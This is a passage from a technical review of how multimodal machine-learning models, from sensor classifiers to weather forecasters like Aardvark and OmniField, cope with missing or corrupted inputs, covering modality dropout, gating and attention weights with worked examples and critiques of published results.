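| ShaSpec | 0.65 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.44 |
| MAESTRO | 0.77 → 0.71 | 0.83 → 0.74 |

MAESTRO is the most accurate throughout, but the transformer loses about as much accuracy, which suggests that the training accounts for much of the robustness. On WESAD with 40% of the input missing, removing dropout from MAESTRO lowered its accuracy from 0.71 to 0.62, and removing the expert layer lowered it to 0.50.

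Dropout did not clearly hurt performance on complete data. On WESAD, MAESTRO scored 0.78 with dropout and 0.76 without it. Adding dropout to the transformer raised its accuracy from 0.63 to 0.67 on WESAD and from 0.83 to 0.88 on DSADS, a dataset of body-motion recordings, but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.72 on DaliaHAR. Differences of this size could be due to chance variation between runs.

#### What the router responds to

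Mohapatra and colleagues plot which of eight experts the router chooses for different sets of available modalities. The choices vary with the set, and they interpret this as a sign that experts specialise in particular combinations. The plot includes no corrupted inputs, so it doesn't show whether a noisy sensor changes the choice. Even if noise did change the choice, the new expert might rely on that sensor just as heavily. Zheng and colleagues list interpretable routing among the open problems for such models.

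In a small separate experiment, Mohapatra and colleagues corrupted the values from some of the WESAD sensors at test time, without having trained MAESTRO on such faults. The table gives MAESTRO's accuracy.

| Condition | Chest accelerometer | Wrist pulse, skin conductance and temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Missing | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Replaced with random noise | 0.61 | 0.63 |
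| Noise added | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Noise and spikes added | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Replacing a sensor's readings with noise was hardly worse than declaring the sensor missing. MAESTRO may have discounted the noise, or the noise may have been too weak to change many answers beyond those that depended on the lost information. The test that added spikes to the chest accelerometer's signal is more informative. With noise alone, the accelerometer was still useful, but with spikes added, the result was no better than without the accelerometer. If MAESTRO had recognised the spikes, it could have used the rest of the signal.

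Known gaps within a recording caused a similar problem. Hiding the first quarter of the three wrist recordings reduced accuracy to 0.60, compared with 0.61 when those sensors were missing completely. MAESTRO had trained with whole modalities missing, but not with gaps within them.

The model was also slightly more accurate on DaliaHAR when a mask removed all the modalities except the two accelerometers, even though every sensor was working properly. Its accuracy was 0.85 with the mask and 0.83 with all five modalities. So it hadn't fully learned to discount weak inputs.

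### The limits of dropout in MuteBench

*MuteBench* tests MAESTRO and five other models on nine medical and wearable-sensor classification datasets with over 125,000 samples in total. It runs each model on each dataset under five conditions, with three random seeds per condition, for 810 runs. It scores them by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

In one kind of test, each channel has a 20% or 50% chance of being missing. The benchmark's term for this is "modality missing", but in this report a single signal such as one ECG lead is a channel, not a modality. In the other, every channel is present but has gaps that together cover 20% or 50% of its recording. Each gap lasts 5–10% of the recording.

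MAESTRO trains with its own modality dropout, which rises to 40%. The five other models train on data with the same kind and rate of missingness as the test data. Their scores therefore measure how well they can adapt to a failure known in advance, not to an unexpected one.

#### Does protection stop at the training rate?

On PPG-DaLiA, a dataset of wearable recordings, MAESTRO's score fell from 0.956 to 0.864 at the 50% missing rate, the largest drop of any model. *MuteBench* attributes this to MAESTRO's training, which capped dropout at 40%, and concludes that dropout reliably protects a model only up to the highest rate used in training. It recommends training for the worst failure expected in use.

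There is little evidence that MAESTRO's protection against missing inputs stops at 40%, the limit used in training. The researchers never varied that limit. At a 20% missing rate, well within the training range, MAESTRO's score had already dropped by 0.025 on one dataset, almost as much as the score of FuseMoE, which dropped the most. At a 50% rate on HAR-UP, a fall-detection dataset, three other models lost more than MAESTRO. The limit may not be strict in training either. If MAESTRO hides each of five modalities independently with a probability of 40%, nearly a third of the training examples lose three or more. Training versions with limits of 20%, 40% and 60%, and testing each version at every rate, would show whether protection stops at the limit.

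#### Missing channels and gaps within channels

The table gives the average loss in AUROC across the six models on six of the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Channels | Time steps | Half the channels missing | Half of each record missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, intensive care | 30 | 48 | 0.065 | 0.012 |
| Challenge-2012, intensive care | 42 | 48 | 0.069 | 0.015 |
| Sleep-EDF, sleep stages | 5 | 3,000 | 0.067 | 0.028 |
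| PPG-DaLiA, activities | 9 | 256 | 0.048 | 0.028 |
| Chapman, heart rhythm | 12 | 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.042 |
| WESAD, emotional state | 2 | 480 | 0.030 | 0.033 |

Missing channels do much more damage than gaps on the two intensive-care datasets. *MuteBench* attributes this to the datasets' many channels and short records, in which each gap covers only a few time steps. On Chapman and WESAD, gaps do slightly more damage. Record length alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Sleep-EDF has by far the longest records and missing channels still do more damage there.

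MAESTRO was also less robust to gaps than to missing channels. On Sleep-EDF, gaps covering half of each record lowered its score by 0.078 and the other models' scores by at most 0.045. Only MAESTRO had not trained on such gaps, so the result supports the view that a model learns to handle the kind of missing data it trains on.

#### Filling the gaps

The researchers also tried filling in the missing data in PTB-XL, a dataset of 12-channel heart recordings. They trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to reconstruct missing segments, then trained three classifiers on the completed recordings. The table gives the change in AUROC from using reconstructions instead of zeros at the 50% rate.

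| Classifier | Gaps within channels | Whole channels missing |
|---|---|---|
| Flex-MoE | +0.038 | −0.028 |
| CLIMB | +0.014 | −0.007 |
| ShaSpec | +0.001 | −0.021 |

*MuteBench* attributes Flex-MoE's large gain to expert routing that is especially sensitive to corrupted inputs, but doesn't report how the router's choices changed. A simpler explanation is that Flex-MoE had the most to regain. Gaps had reduced its performance by 0.066, compared with 0.040 for CLIMB and 0.007 for ShaSpec, and the three models' gains rank in the same order. The "corrupted" inputs here are gaps filled with zeros, not false readings.

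The diffusion model failed to reconstruct channels that were missing entirely because it fills each channel using only that channel's own readings. When a channel has no readings, the model generates a plausible heartbeat unrelated to the patient's, which is harder for a classifier to discount than an obvious gap.

### Withholding observations from weather models

Apart from the landmark-visibility study described earlier, there is little evidence on modality dropout in forecasting. In a related test, researchers withhold one type of observation from larger weather models.

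Aardvark Weather forecasts directly from satellite, weather-station, ship and balloon observations. Its encoder estimates the current state of the atmosphere, a second network advances that state one day at a time, and a third produces local forecasts. In *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, Allen, Markou and colleagues (2025) removed one source or group of sources at a time and retrained the encoder without it. Removing all satellite data greatly increased the error for every variable. The most important satellite instruments were sounders in low orbit, which measure temperature and humidity at different heights. Weather stations, ships and balloons mattered most for conditions at the surface.

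These errors are for the estimated starting state, not the forecast. Because Allen and colleagues retrained the encoder, their test measures how much useful information each source adds. It doesn't show how well a model trained on a satellite's data performs when that satellite fails.

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, tested that more directly by withholding one source at run time without retraining. They first modified Aardvark to produce 49 slightly different forecasts, using random noise in the encoder and randomly switching off units in the forecasting network. To withhold a source, they set its features to zero, as Aardvark already does wherever a source has no data, such as between satellite passes. The model's training data had therefore contained local gaps throughout. The training data probably also included a period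 with no data from IASI, an infrared sounder, because IASI's record starts nine months after the others.

Withholding IASI raised the encoder's part of the variance by 66–84% over the first four days, but the total variance changed by only −3% to +4%. The encoder accounts for just 13% of the total after one day, and the other part fell slightly. Withholding the weather balloons changed every part by about 1% or less.

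The encoder thus became less certain, without any retraining, when IASI, an important source, was missing, although the total spread of the forecasts barely changed. These figures measure the forecasts' spread, not their error, so they don't show whether the model used its other sources more effectively.

GraphDOP, from ECMWF, also learns to forecast from observations alone. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) measures how sensitive its forecasts are to different observations. As a next step, the paper proposes withholding observations either from the training data or from the input at run time, which would separate the value of a source from the model's ability to forecast without it.

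ECMWF's *A comparison of observing system experiments with the physics based IFS* (2026) compares how withholding observations affects a physics-based model and AIFS, a machine-learning model. AIFS starts from a finished analysis of the atmosphere, so the withheld observations affect it only through the data assimilation that produces the analysis. The comparison therefore can't show how a network combines raw observations.

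*ClimateEdge*, a study of electricity demand, reports how forecast error in extreme weather changed when weather inputs were removed from both training and use. Removing all of them raised the mean absolute error by 48.0%. Removing only the flag for extreme weather raised it by 31.7%, and removing only temperature raised it by 21.6%. Removing any one of humidity, precipitation and wind speed raised it by between 8.6% and 10.2%. As with Aardvark's retrained encoder, these figures measure how much the inputs improve the forecast, not how the model responds when an input suddenly fails.

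#### When the instrument changes

None of these tests gives a weather model wrong observations. Almeida and colleagues suggest their method could help audit corrupted inputs, but say this needs further study. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that models relying only on observations would be vulnerable to calibration changes as well as interruptions.

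Allen and colleagues didn't correct instrument biases in Aardvark's input, because the encoder can learn to correct them during training. If a satellite has always read 1 °C too high, the network can learn to subtract 1 °C. If the offset first appears after training, the network hasn't learned to correct it, and the readings aren't marked as missing.

Allen and colleagues propose regularly retraining the model on the latest few months of data to keep up with such changes. This could work for a lasting drift, but only once enough affected data have accumulated. If engineers then recalibrated the instrument, the learned correction would introduce errors until the model was retrained.

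## Gates and attention weights that discount a modality

Retraining can correct for a lasting fault, but a sensor may fail and recover within a day. A gate is a learned function that computes a new weight for each modality every time the model runs, so it could lower a faulty thermometer's weight in the morning and restore it after a repair. Researchers have mostly tested whether gates do this in classification, where the arithmetic of a gate is the same as in forecasting. None of the experiments below involves forecasting future measurements. The closest is a classification task, predicting whether a patient will die within 48 hours.

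### How a softmax gate works

Suppose that three encoders have turned the morning's temperature, humidity and wind readings into feature vectors h₁, h₂ and h₃. A small network gives each vector a score s. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the model adds up the weighted features:

wₘ = exp(sₘ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃

The rest of the network makes its forecast from z. In this made-up example, the thermometer becomes noisy and its score drops from 2 to −1.

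| | Temperature | Humidity | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, all healthy | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weights, all healthy | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Scores, noisy thermometer | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weights, noisy thermometer | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The humidity and wind scores stay the same, but their weights rise about 2.5-fold because the three weights must sum to 1. Lowering one modality's score therefore gives the others more weight, as routing requires.

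Because the weights have a fixed sum, a softmax gate can't discount every input at once. If a power fault lowered all three scores by 3, the weights wouldn't change. Humidity also keeps 1.65 times the weight of wind unless the humidity or wind score changes, even if wind is the better substitute for temperature.

An attention layer derives a vector called a key from each modality's features and computes the modality's score as the dot product of the key and another vector, the query. An attention layer that gives each modality a single weight is a softmax gate.

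### Small weights on large features

Temperature contributes w₁h₁ to the fused features, which depends on the size of h₁ as well as the weight. If one temperature feature is 4 when the sensor is healthy, it contributes 0.63 × 4 = 2.5. If noise raises that feature to 40 and the weight falls to 0.08, it contributes 0.08 × 40 = 3.2, more than before despite the lower weight. Normalising the features before weighting them would limit this effect.

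A modality's weight can also reflect only part of its influence on the output. Some networks also send the readings along a second path that bypasses the gate. The readings affect the weights too, so a change in temperature can alter how much the model uses humidity. To measure reliance, researchers still have to change a modality's readings and measure how much the output changes.

### What could teach a gate to respond

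The usual training signal is the error of the final forecast. Let g be the gradient of that error with respect to z, which gives the direction in which z would have to move to make the error grow fastest. The chain rule then gives

change in error per unit of score sₘ = wₘ × g · (hₘ − z).

Training lowers a modality's score if its features pull z in a direction that increases the error.

In late fusion, each hₘ is a forecast. Suppose a faulty thermometer leads to a forecast of 24 °C, humidity gives 21 °C, wind gives 20 °C, and the true temperature is 21 °C. With the healthy weights, the combined forecast is 22.7 °C. The formula gives 2.8 for temperature, −1.4 for humidity and −1.3 for wind, so a training step lowers temperature's score and raises the other two.

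This step trains the gate to put less weight on temperature for this input, but it doesn't identify the thermometer as faulty. If similar errors keep occurring when the temperature readings scatter widely, the gate can learn to lower the weight in response to the scatter.

A gate trained on clean records has little chance to learn to discount a failing sensor, because those records contain no cases in which a sensor becomes less reliable. The gate can learn to give wind more weight on some nights than on others, but that response to the weather may not carry over to a broken wind gauge.

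The factor wₘ in the formula also makes a gate that has nearly closed during training slow to reopen, because a modality with a weight of, say, 0.001 receives very small corrections.

### When varying weights reduce error

Zhang and colleagues, in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data* (2023), derived a condition under which varying weights should help late fusion. They worked on classification, but the core of the argument also applies to squared forecast errors. The squared error of a weighted average of forecasts is never larger than the weighted average of their squared errors. Averaging over many examples gives

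average error ≤ the sum over m of [mean(wₘ) × mean(eₘ) + cov(wₘ, eₘ)],

where eₘ is the squared error of modality m's own forecast and cov is the covariance. Fixed weights have zero covariance with anything. Weights that fall as a modality's own error rises have negative covariance, which lowers the limit on the average error. Weights that rise with the error raise it.

In the earlier example, thermometer A is noisy half the time and thermometer B never is. The best weight for A is 0.8 when it is healthy and 0.31 when it is noisy, an average of 0.55. Compared with a fixed weight of 0.55, varying the weight lowers the upper limit on the error from 4.55 to 3.57, because the covariance is −0.98. The actual error falls from 2.33 to 1.78. The limit is about twice the actual error because it ignores the way A's and B's random errors partly cancel.

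The condition applies to a modality's error, whatever its cause. Readings from a working thermometer also lead to a poor forecast on the morning before a cold front, and the condition favours a low weight then too. A gate can therefore meet the condition without detecting any sensor faults.

### ARGate's extra training losses

An early attempt to train gates toward this behaviour predates the theorem. Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*, found that the weights in an earlier gated network, NetGated, often failed to reflect which inputs mattered. NetGated sometimes did worse than a network without gates. Their own design, ARGate, adds an auxiliary network for each modality, which must perform the whole task from that modality alone. Training minimises

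L + α × the sum over k of wₖLₖ + β × the sum over k of (wₖ − tₖ)²,

where L is the main network's loss, Lₖ is the loss of the auxiliary network for modality k, and tₖ is a target weight that falls as Lₖ rises. The last term pulls each weight toward its target. The middle term trains the auxiliary networks, and multiplying by wₖ stops a completely corrupted input from dominating the total. In the first version, a fixed formula sets the targets. In a later version, a small network learns them, under the constraint that a modality's target can never rise as its own loss rises.

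These losses give ARGate's gate a more direct training signal than the final error does, but computing them requires the correct answer, so they are available only in training. In use, the gate has to detect a corrupted input from its features alone.

Shim and colleagues tested ARGate on recognising human activities from nine motion signals, identifying drivers from 15 vehicle measurements, and detecting cars with a camera and a laser scanner. For the first two tasks, they simulated a failed sensor by replacing its readings with random noise, and they prepared corrupted data for both training and testing. The largest accuracy gains they report are 8.49% over a network without gates and 13.39% over NetGated.

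It is uncertain how much of this improvement comes from the gate. Shim and colleagues state that a weight of zero can shut off a failing sensor, but their normalisation seems to rule that out. As they describe it, a sigmoid first squeezes each score to between 0 and 1, and a softmax then converts the results into weights. If so, no weight can be more than e, or about 2.7, times another. With eight of nine sensors broken, the working one could receive at most e/(e + 8), or about 0.25, of the weight. The other three quarters or so would fall on noise, which later layers would have to remove.

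### A selector trained on corrupted inputs

Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the attention weights in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*. Their network is named after a cognitive science theory in which specialised brain systems share a workspace of limited capacity. Encoders map each modality into one shared space, where the network takes a weighted average of the encodings.

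The small attention layer that sets the weights, called the selector, first averages the modalities equally and derives its query from that average. It then compares the query with a key from each modality and applies a softmax. Training had three stages:

1. The researchers trained the encoders on clean data, using random weights to combine the modalities.
2. They froze the encoders and trained classifiers on clean data.
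3. They froze the classifiers too, and trained only the selector, on corrupted data.

Since only the selector changes in the third stage, any robustness gained there must come from the weights.

Both tasks involve classifying static data. In Simple Shapes, the model predicts properties such as a shape's colour and size from an image, a text description and a list of numerical attributes. The researchers added random noise to two of these three modalities. In MM-IMDb, the model predicts a film's genres from its poster and plot summary, and the researchers corrupted one of the two.

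After training at the highest corruption level, the selector tended to give a modality less weight the more corrupted it was, with a correlation of −0.64 on Simple Shapes and −0.29 on MM-IMDb. A linear relationship with corruption therefore accounts for about 41% of the variation in the weights on Simple Shapes and 8% on MM-IMDb. The weaker correlation on MM-IMDb may be partly because even the heaviest corruption lowered performance by only 7%, so discounting the corrupted modality could improve performance only slightly.

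#### Recognising a modality that had always been noisy

Bertin-Johannet and colleagues tested whether a selector simply learns which modalities to ignore. They kept one modality in Simple Shapes noisy throughout the selector's training, then allowed it to be clean in the test, sometimes as the only clean modality. A selector that had learned to ignore that modality would have failed when it was the only clean one, but accuracy fell by less than 5%.

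In another test, they trained the selector on two modalities and then added the third. The selector weighted the new modality much like the familiar ones, high when it was clean and low when it was noisy. It probably transfers well because it computes every modality's key with the same learned function, in a space where the encoders have already aligned the modalities. These two tests are good evidence that routing can resume using a modality when it is clean, which fixed weights can't do.

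The selector also did better than two other gated networks at most of the corruption levels it hadn't trained on. It trained only 4,544 parameters on the corrupted shapes, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 for the other two. But all three networks struggled when the corruption level differed between training and testing.

The faults were also fairly easy to recognise. On Simple Shapes, the researchers added the noise to the encoded inputs, with a standard deviation of 5 in the transfer tests. Noise that strong can produce values unlike those of any clean example. The study included no faults that produce ordinary values, such as a thermometer that is stuck at 15 °C or reads 3 °C too high.

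#### Training the selector without corruption

Bertin-Johannet and colleagues also trained a selector together with the encoders on MM-IMDb without the simulated corruptions. Its F1 score, which combines the rates of false and missed labels, was 65.3 out of 100, compared with 60.4 for the same network with random weights. Random weights are a poor baseline because they add their own disturbance. A comparison with equal or learned fixed weights would show whether the gain came from adjusting the weights to each film.

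### Weights trained only on missing inputs

The selector was trained on corrupted inputs. In *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied training without them, hiding whole modalities but never corrupting one. Both of their tasks are clinical classification.

For each modality m, an encoder estimates a hidden state μₘ and a precision τₘ, which is one divided by the variance. A second small network produces a reliability weight rₘ between 0 and 1. The fused estimate is

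μ = (the sum over m of rₘτₘμₘ) / (1 + the sum over m of rₘτₘ).

This is inverse-variance weighting with an extra factor r. The 1 in the denominator represents a default estimate of zero. These weights don't have to sum to 1, so the model can discount every modality at once and fall back on the default, which a softmax gate can't do.

rₘ and τₘ affect the fused estimate only through their product, the effective precision rₘτₘ, so halving rₘ while doubling τₘ would leave the estimate unchanged. A fall in rₘ alone therefore doesn't prove that a modality has lost influence, and τₘ has to be checked as well.

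In the first task, the model detects an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and laboratory results. At test time, the researchers made the X-ray blurry and noisy, added noise to the ECG, or replaced the laboratory results with random numbers. The table compares the most severe corruption with clean inputs, for which the AUROC was 0.758.

| Modality | Weight r | Effective precision | AUROC, corrupted | AUROC, missing |
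|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.554 → 0.570 | 0.566 → 0.590 | 0.757 | 0.685 |
| ECG | 0.447 → 0.513 | 0.123 → 0.230 | 0.745 | 0.728 |
| Laboratory results | 0.366 → 0.107 | 0.140 → 0.027 | 0.769 | 0.766 |

The laboratory weight fell steadily as corruption increased, as intended. The ECG weight fell to 0.357 under moderate corruption but rose above its clean value under severe corruption. The ECG's effective precision nearly doubled even though its readings had become less useful. Severe noise may have pushed the ECG features beyond anything in the training data, where nothing constrains the weighting network's output. The X-ray weight rose slightly, which was reasonable because the blurred X-ray was still almost as useful as the clean one.

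#### Whether the falling laboratory weight helped

The AUROC can't show that discounting the laboratory results helped. It rose slightly when the laboratory values were random and was about as high when they were missing, so the model lost nothing without them. A simpler version with no reliability weights also improved under the same corruption, from 0.721 to 0.728.

If the average precisions are typical of individual patients, the laboratory results' share of the fused estimate fell from about 8% to 2%. Roughly 60% of the lost share went to the default estimate, which made the model more cautious, and the rest went to the X-ray and ECG. Only the shift to the X-ray and ECG counts as routing by the definition used here.

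A more direct comparison adds reliability weights to the simpler model without changing its training. Under severe ECG noise, the AUROC fell by 0.030 with the weights and by 0.009 without them. This difference is about as large as the typical variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that the weights hurt performance, but it shows no sign that they help.

In the second task, Palo and colleagues predicted death within 48 hours from four modalities. Severe corruption changed each weight by less than 0.01, and three of the four rose. The weights were more useful when modalities were missing, raising the average validation AUROC from 0.810 to 0.825 in a comparison with otherwise identical training. Training on missing modalities thus helped the model handle them better, but its weights didn't respond reliably to corrupted ones.

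### BioSync's attention and its separate quality gate

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues compared BioSync's nearly equal attention weights with each modality's contribution and reliability. The network classifies people from summary measurements of heart-rate variability, brain activity, movement and speech. One path combines the four modalities using attention, and a parallel linear path takes all the measurements without attention weights. Most of the experiments use simulated people, so the researchers knew the true quality of every sensor.

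The study measured each modality's contribution by replacing it with its training average and recording how much the AUROC fell. Across seven simulated scenarios, the average attention weights stayed between 0.249 and 0.251, but the fall in AUROC ranged from about zero to 0.041. In one scenario, speech carried no information, and replacing it did not lower the AUROC. Replacing heart-rate variability lowered it by 0.037, yet both modalities had a weight of 0.250. The rank correlation between weight and contribution averaged 0.07 over the seven scenarios.

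These averages could hide changes from person to person. In another experiment, the researchers added bursts of error to the heart and brain recordings in both the training and test data, then checked whether a person's weights depended on how much of the recording the bursts had corrupted. The correlations were between −0.08 and 0.02 for the heart data and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the brain data. So training on corrupted data alone did not make this attention layer adjust its weights to the amount of corruption.

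#### Why noise left the weights unchanged

BioSync's design explains much of this result. Its query is the same for every person, and each key is a linear function of measurements that average zero, so random noise is as likely to raise an attention score as to lower it. The features that the weights multiply also grow with the noise, as in the earlier example of a small weight on a large feature.

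The global-workspace selector computes its query from the inputs, so its scores include products of a modality's features with themselves. These products can grow with the noise, whether the noise is positive or negative. That may be why the selector learned to respond to noise, but nobody has tested the two designs on the same data.

Making the weights vary more did not improve predictions. In a scenario with unreliable sensors, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues sharpened the attention by changing a setting. The standard deviation of the weights across people rose from 0.02 to about 0.09, but the AUROC stayed at 0.78. Longer training with a different optimiser produced a similar spread, and the AUROC fell to 0.72. So weights that differ between inputs are not evidence that the model gives more weight to the better sensors.

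#### An advantage that came from more training copies

BioSync at first seemed more robust to noise than logistic regression on the same measurements. The researchers replaced one randomly chosen modality with strong random noise in 30% of the training cases and up to half of the test cases. On the simulated task of detecting cognitive impairment, BioSync's AUROC was 0.008 to 0.018 higher than that of logistic regression whenever the test data included noise.

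But BioSync had trained on more corrupted data than logistic regression. It received newly drawn noise in each of its 500 passes through the training set, whereas logistic regression received only three corrupted copies. Training logistic regression on 100 copies shrank the difference to between −0.003 and 0.001, so the apparent benefit of attention had come from seeing more examples of noise.

BioSync kept its advantage under the fairer comparison on a second simulated task, detecting metabolic risk from two modalities. It was ahead by 0.025 to 0.053 when at least 20% of the test cases were corrupted. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues suggest that a nonlinear network can limit the effect of extremely large values, while a linear model can't, but they didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, the network gains robustness by limiting the effect of all large inputs, without identifying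 which sensor has failed.

The burst experiment is an example of robustness without any such adjustment. When the bursts affected only heart and brain data, the AUROC of logistic regression barely fell, from 0.921 to 0.913. Training could give those two modalities smaller weights in every recording, corrupted or not. When the bursts could affect any modality, none was always safe to rely on, and the AUROC fell from 0.930 to 0.821. BioSync did about as well as logistic regression in both cases.

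#### A gate that received a quality indicator

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues then built a gate that doesn't have to infer reliability from the measurements. In a simulated scenario, each modality had a 35% chance of being degraded by extra noise, in training and test data alike. The gate received an indicator q for each modality, equal to 1 for a healthy sensor and 0 for a degraded one, plus a small random error. It multiplied that modality's contribution to the linear path by

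2 × sigmoid(γ + 32δ × (q − 0.5)),

where γ and δ are learned. Both start at zero, which gives a multiplier of 1, so the gate has no effect until training changes them.

The gate's output had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the true state of the sensors, compared with 0.24 for the attention weights. When 35% of sensors are degraded, even a continuous score that perfectly separates healthy from degraded sensors reaches only about 0.83, so 0.78 is close to the maximum for a continuous score. The indicator given to the gate scored 0.82, so the gate passed on most of the information it received but did not discover which sensors were bad.

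The next table gives the AUROC in this scenario for several ways of using the indicator.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no indicator | 0.781 |
| BioSync, no indicator | 0.783 |
| BioSync, indicator as an extra input to attention | 0.782 |
| BioSync with the gate on its linear path | 0.828 |
| Gated linear model without attention | 0.845 |
| Average of separate models, weighted by the indicator | 0.844 |

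Giving the attention layer the indicator made no difference, but multiplying by a function of the indicator helped considerably. The gated linear model did best without the attention path. A weighted average of separate models, a simple form of late fusion, did equally well.

When the answer depended mainly on a combination of heart and brain data, the gate's rank correlation with sensor quality fell to between 0.11 and 0.15, although the indicator was as accurate as before. The gate learns only through the linear path, where neither modality was useful by itself, so changing their multipliers would have done little to reduce the training loss.

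#### The test on real recordings

A real device would need to produce the indicator from its own signals, for example with a separately trained fault detector. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues tried a simple indicator based on wrist movement on two stress-recognition datasets. They predicted that the gate would help most in the third of the recordings with the most movement. The gate changed the AUROC there by −0.005 in one dataset and 0.007 in the other, and both confidence intervals included zero.

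This was a weak test of the gate because movement was already one of the model's inputs and was related to stress as well as to signal quality. In one dataset, 48% of the recordings with the most movement came from periods of stress, compared with 20% of those with the least. The researchers propose computing the indicator from the shape of the pulse signal instead, which would measure recording quality more directly.

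## Repeated exchange between modalities in OmniField

All the gated networks described above perform classification, while OmniField forecasts future measurements. It exchanges information between modalities several times before forecasting, and has no gate that gives each modality a single weight. Valencia and colleagues claim that this exchange routes information around noisy modalities.

### From scattered readings to a forecast anywhere

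OmniField is a conditioned neural field. A neural field is a network that takes a place and a time and returns a value, such as the temperature in Vienna three hours from now. A plain neural field stores one day's weather in its weights, so it would need retraining for every new day. A conditioned neural field also takes a summary of the latest readings, so one trained network works for any day.

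OmniField makes a forecast in four steps:

1. Each modality has its own encoder, which reads that modality's sensor values and their coordinates. It compresses them into a fixed number of feature vectors, called tokens, however many sensors have reported.
2. The tokens of all modalities exchange information over several rounds.
3. A query, consisting of a place and a time, collects information from the tokens through attention.
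4. A small decoder for each target modality turns the result into a forecast value.

The encoders accept readings from any set of places, so a thermometer and a humidity sensor don't need to share a location, and nobody has to fill in a regular grid first.

OmniField's encoder revises the one that Park, Luo and colleagues (2025) built in *SCENT* for forecasting a single modality. The main change is in how it represents coordinates. OmniField converts a coordinate x into cos(2πbx) and sin(2πbx) for many frequencies b, which it draws at random from a normal distribution instead of taking from a fixed list. High frequencies let the forecast vary over short distances, but they could also make the model more sensitive to errors at single stations. Park and colleagues suggest that a competing model, FNO, coped well with noise because it favours low frequencies. Nobody has tested whether OmniField's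 frequencies have the opposite effect.

OmniField receives readings from only one moment, which limits the faults it could recognise. If a thermometer has been stuck at 15 °C since 9 a.m. and the model receives only the noon readings, it lacks the earlier readings that would reveal the fault. It can only compare the noon value with readings from other thermometers and other modalities.

### Two rounds of exchange

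Let Uₘ be the readings of modality m, Eₘ its encoder, and z a vector that summarises all the modalities. For M modalities, round k computes

h(k) = P(E₁(U₁) + z(k), …, E_M(U_M) + z(k))

z(k+1) = (1/n) × the sum over i of hᵢ(k),

where z(0) is zero. The model adds z to every token, joins the tokens of all modalities into one list, and passes the list through P, a stack of self-attention layers. In these layers, every token can take in information from every other token. The n tokens that come out are h₁ to hₙ, and their average is the summary for the next round. Valencia and colleagues call one round multimodal crosstalk and the repetition iterative cross-modal refinement. They use three rounds, and the queries read the tokens from the last one.

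In a made-up example with two rounds, each modality has one token holding one number. The encoders output 3 for temperature, 2 for humidity and 1 for wind. The self-attention step replaces each token with half its own value plus half a weighted average of all three.

With equal attention weights, the weighted average in the first round is 2, so the tokens become 2.5, 2 and 1.5. Their mean, 2, is the new summary. The second round adds this summary to the original encoder outputs, which gives 5, 4 and 3, and self-attention turns these into 4.5, 4 and 3.5.

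Now suppose a fault raises the temperature encoder's output from 3 to 9. The table compares equal attention weights with weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which exclude temperature.

| Case | Tokens after round 1 | Summary passed on | Tokens after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, equal weights | 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 2 | 4.5, 4, 3.5 |
| Faulty, equal weights | 6.5, 3, 2.5 | 4 | 10.5, 7, 6.5 |
| Faulty, temperature ignored | 5.25, 1.75, 1.25 | 2.75 | 8, 4.5, 4 |

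With equal weights, the exchange spreads the temperature fault to the humidity and wind tokens, which both end up 3 too high although their sensors work properly. When attention gives temperature no weight, they are only 0.5 too high. The remaining error arises because the temperature token keeps half its own faulty value and has the same weight in the summary as the other two.

The averaging step can't discount a noisy modality because it gives every token a weight of 1/n. Any discounting has to happen in the learned parts of the model, mainly the attention layers, including the attention from a query to the final tokens. In the last row of the table, a query that gave the temperature token no weight would still receive nearly clean humidity and wind tokens.

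The attention layers could learn to discount noisy inputs. They compute their scores from the tokens themselves, as the global-workspace selector does, so noise can change the scores. But the equations don't guarantee that noisy tokens will get lower scores, and every round feeds the faulty readings in again through the encoder.

### Accuracy on clean inputs

Valencia and colleagues tested OmniField on near-ground temperature, humidity and wind from ClimSim, a climate simulation dataset covering 21,600 locations. They gave the model readings from 432 simulated sensors per modality, spread across 837 locations, and had it forecast the whole map. Only 108 of the 837 locations have all three modalities. Another 162 have only a thermometer, so the model can compare those temperature readings only with readings from other locations.

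The paper describes its data inconsistently. An appendix gives 216 sensors per modality instead of 432, and readings every 20 minutes instead of every hour. If the readings are 20 minutes apart, the longest forecast, six steps ahead, covers two hours instead of six. The appendix also doesn't state whether the 1,000 test snapshots come after the 9,000 training snapshots. If the researchers shuffled the snapshots before splitting them, many test snapshots would closely resemble a training snapshot taken within an hour of them.

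The table gives the root mean squared error on clean inputs. The mid-fusion version combines the encoders' features without the repeated exchange.

| Input | Model | Temperature (K) | Humidity (g/kg) | Wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three modalities | Mid fusion | 1.398 | 0.807 | 4.967 |
| All three modalities | OmniField | 1.073 | 0.664 | 4.859 |
| Temperature only | Mid fusion | 1.887 | 1.024 | 5.155 |
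| Temperature only | OmniField | 1.530 | 0.870 | 5.011 |

With all three modalities, OmniField's error is 23% lower than that of mid fusion for temperature, 18% lower for humidity and 2% lower for wind. In a separate experiment, Valencia and colleagues replaced the exchange with mid fusion and got a temperature error of 1.56 K, which would make OmniField's temperature error 31% lower.

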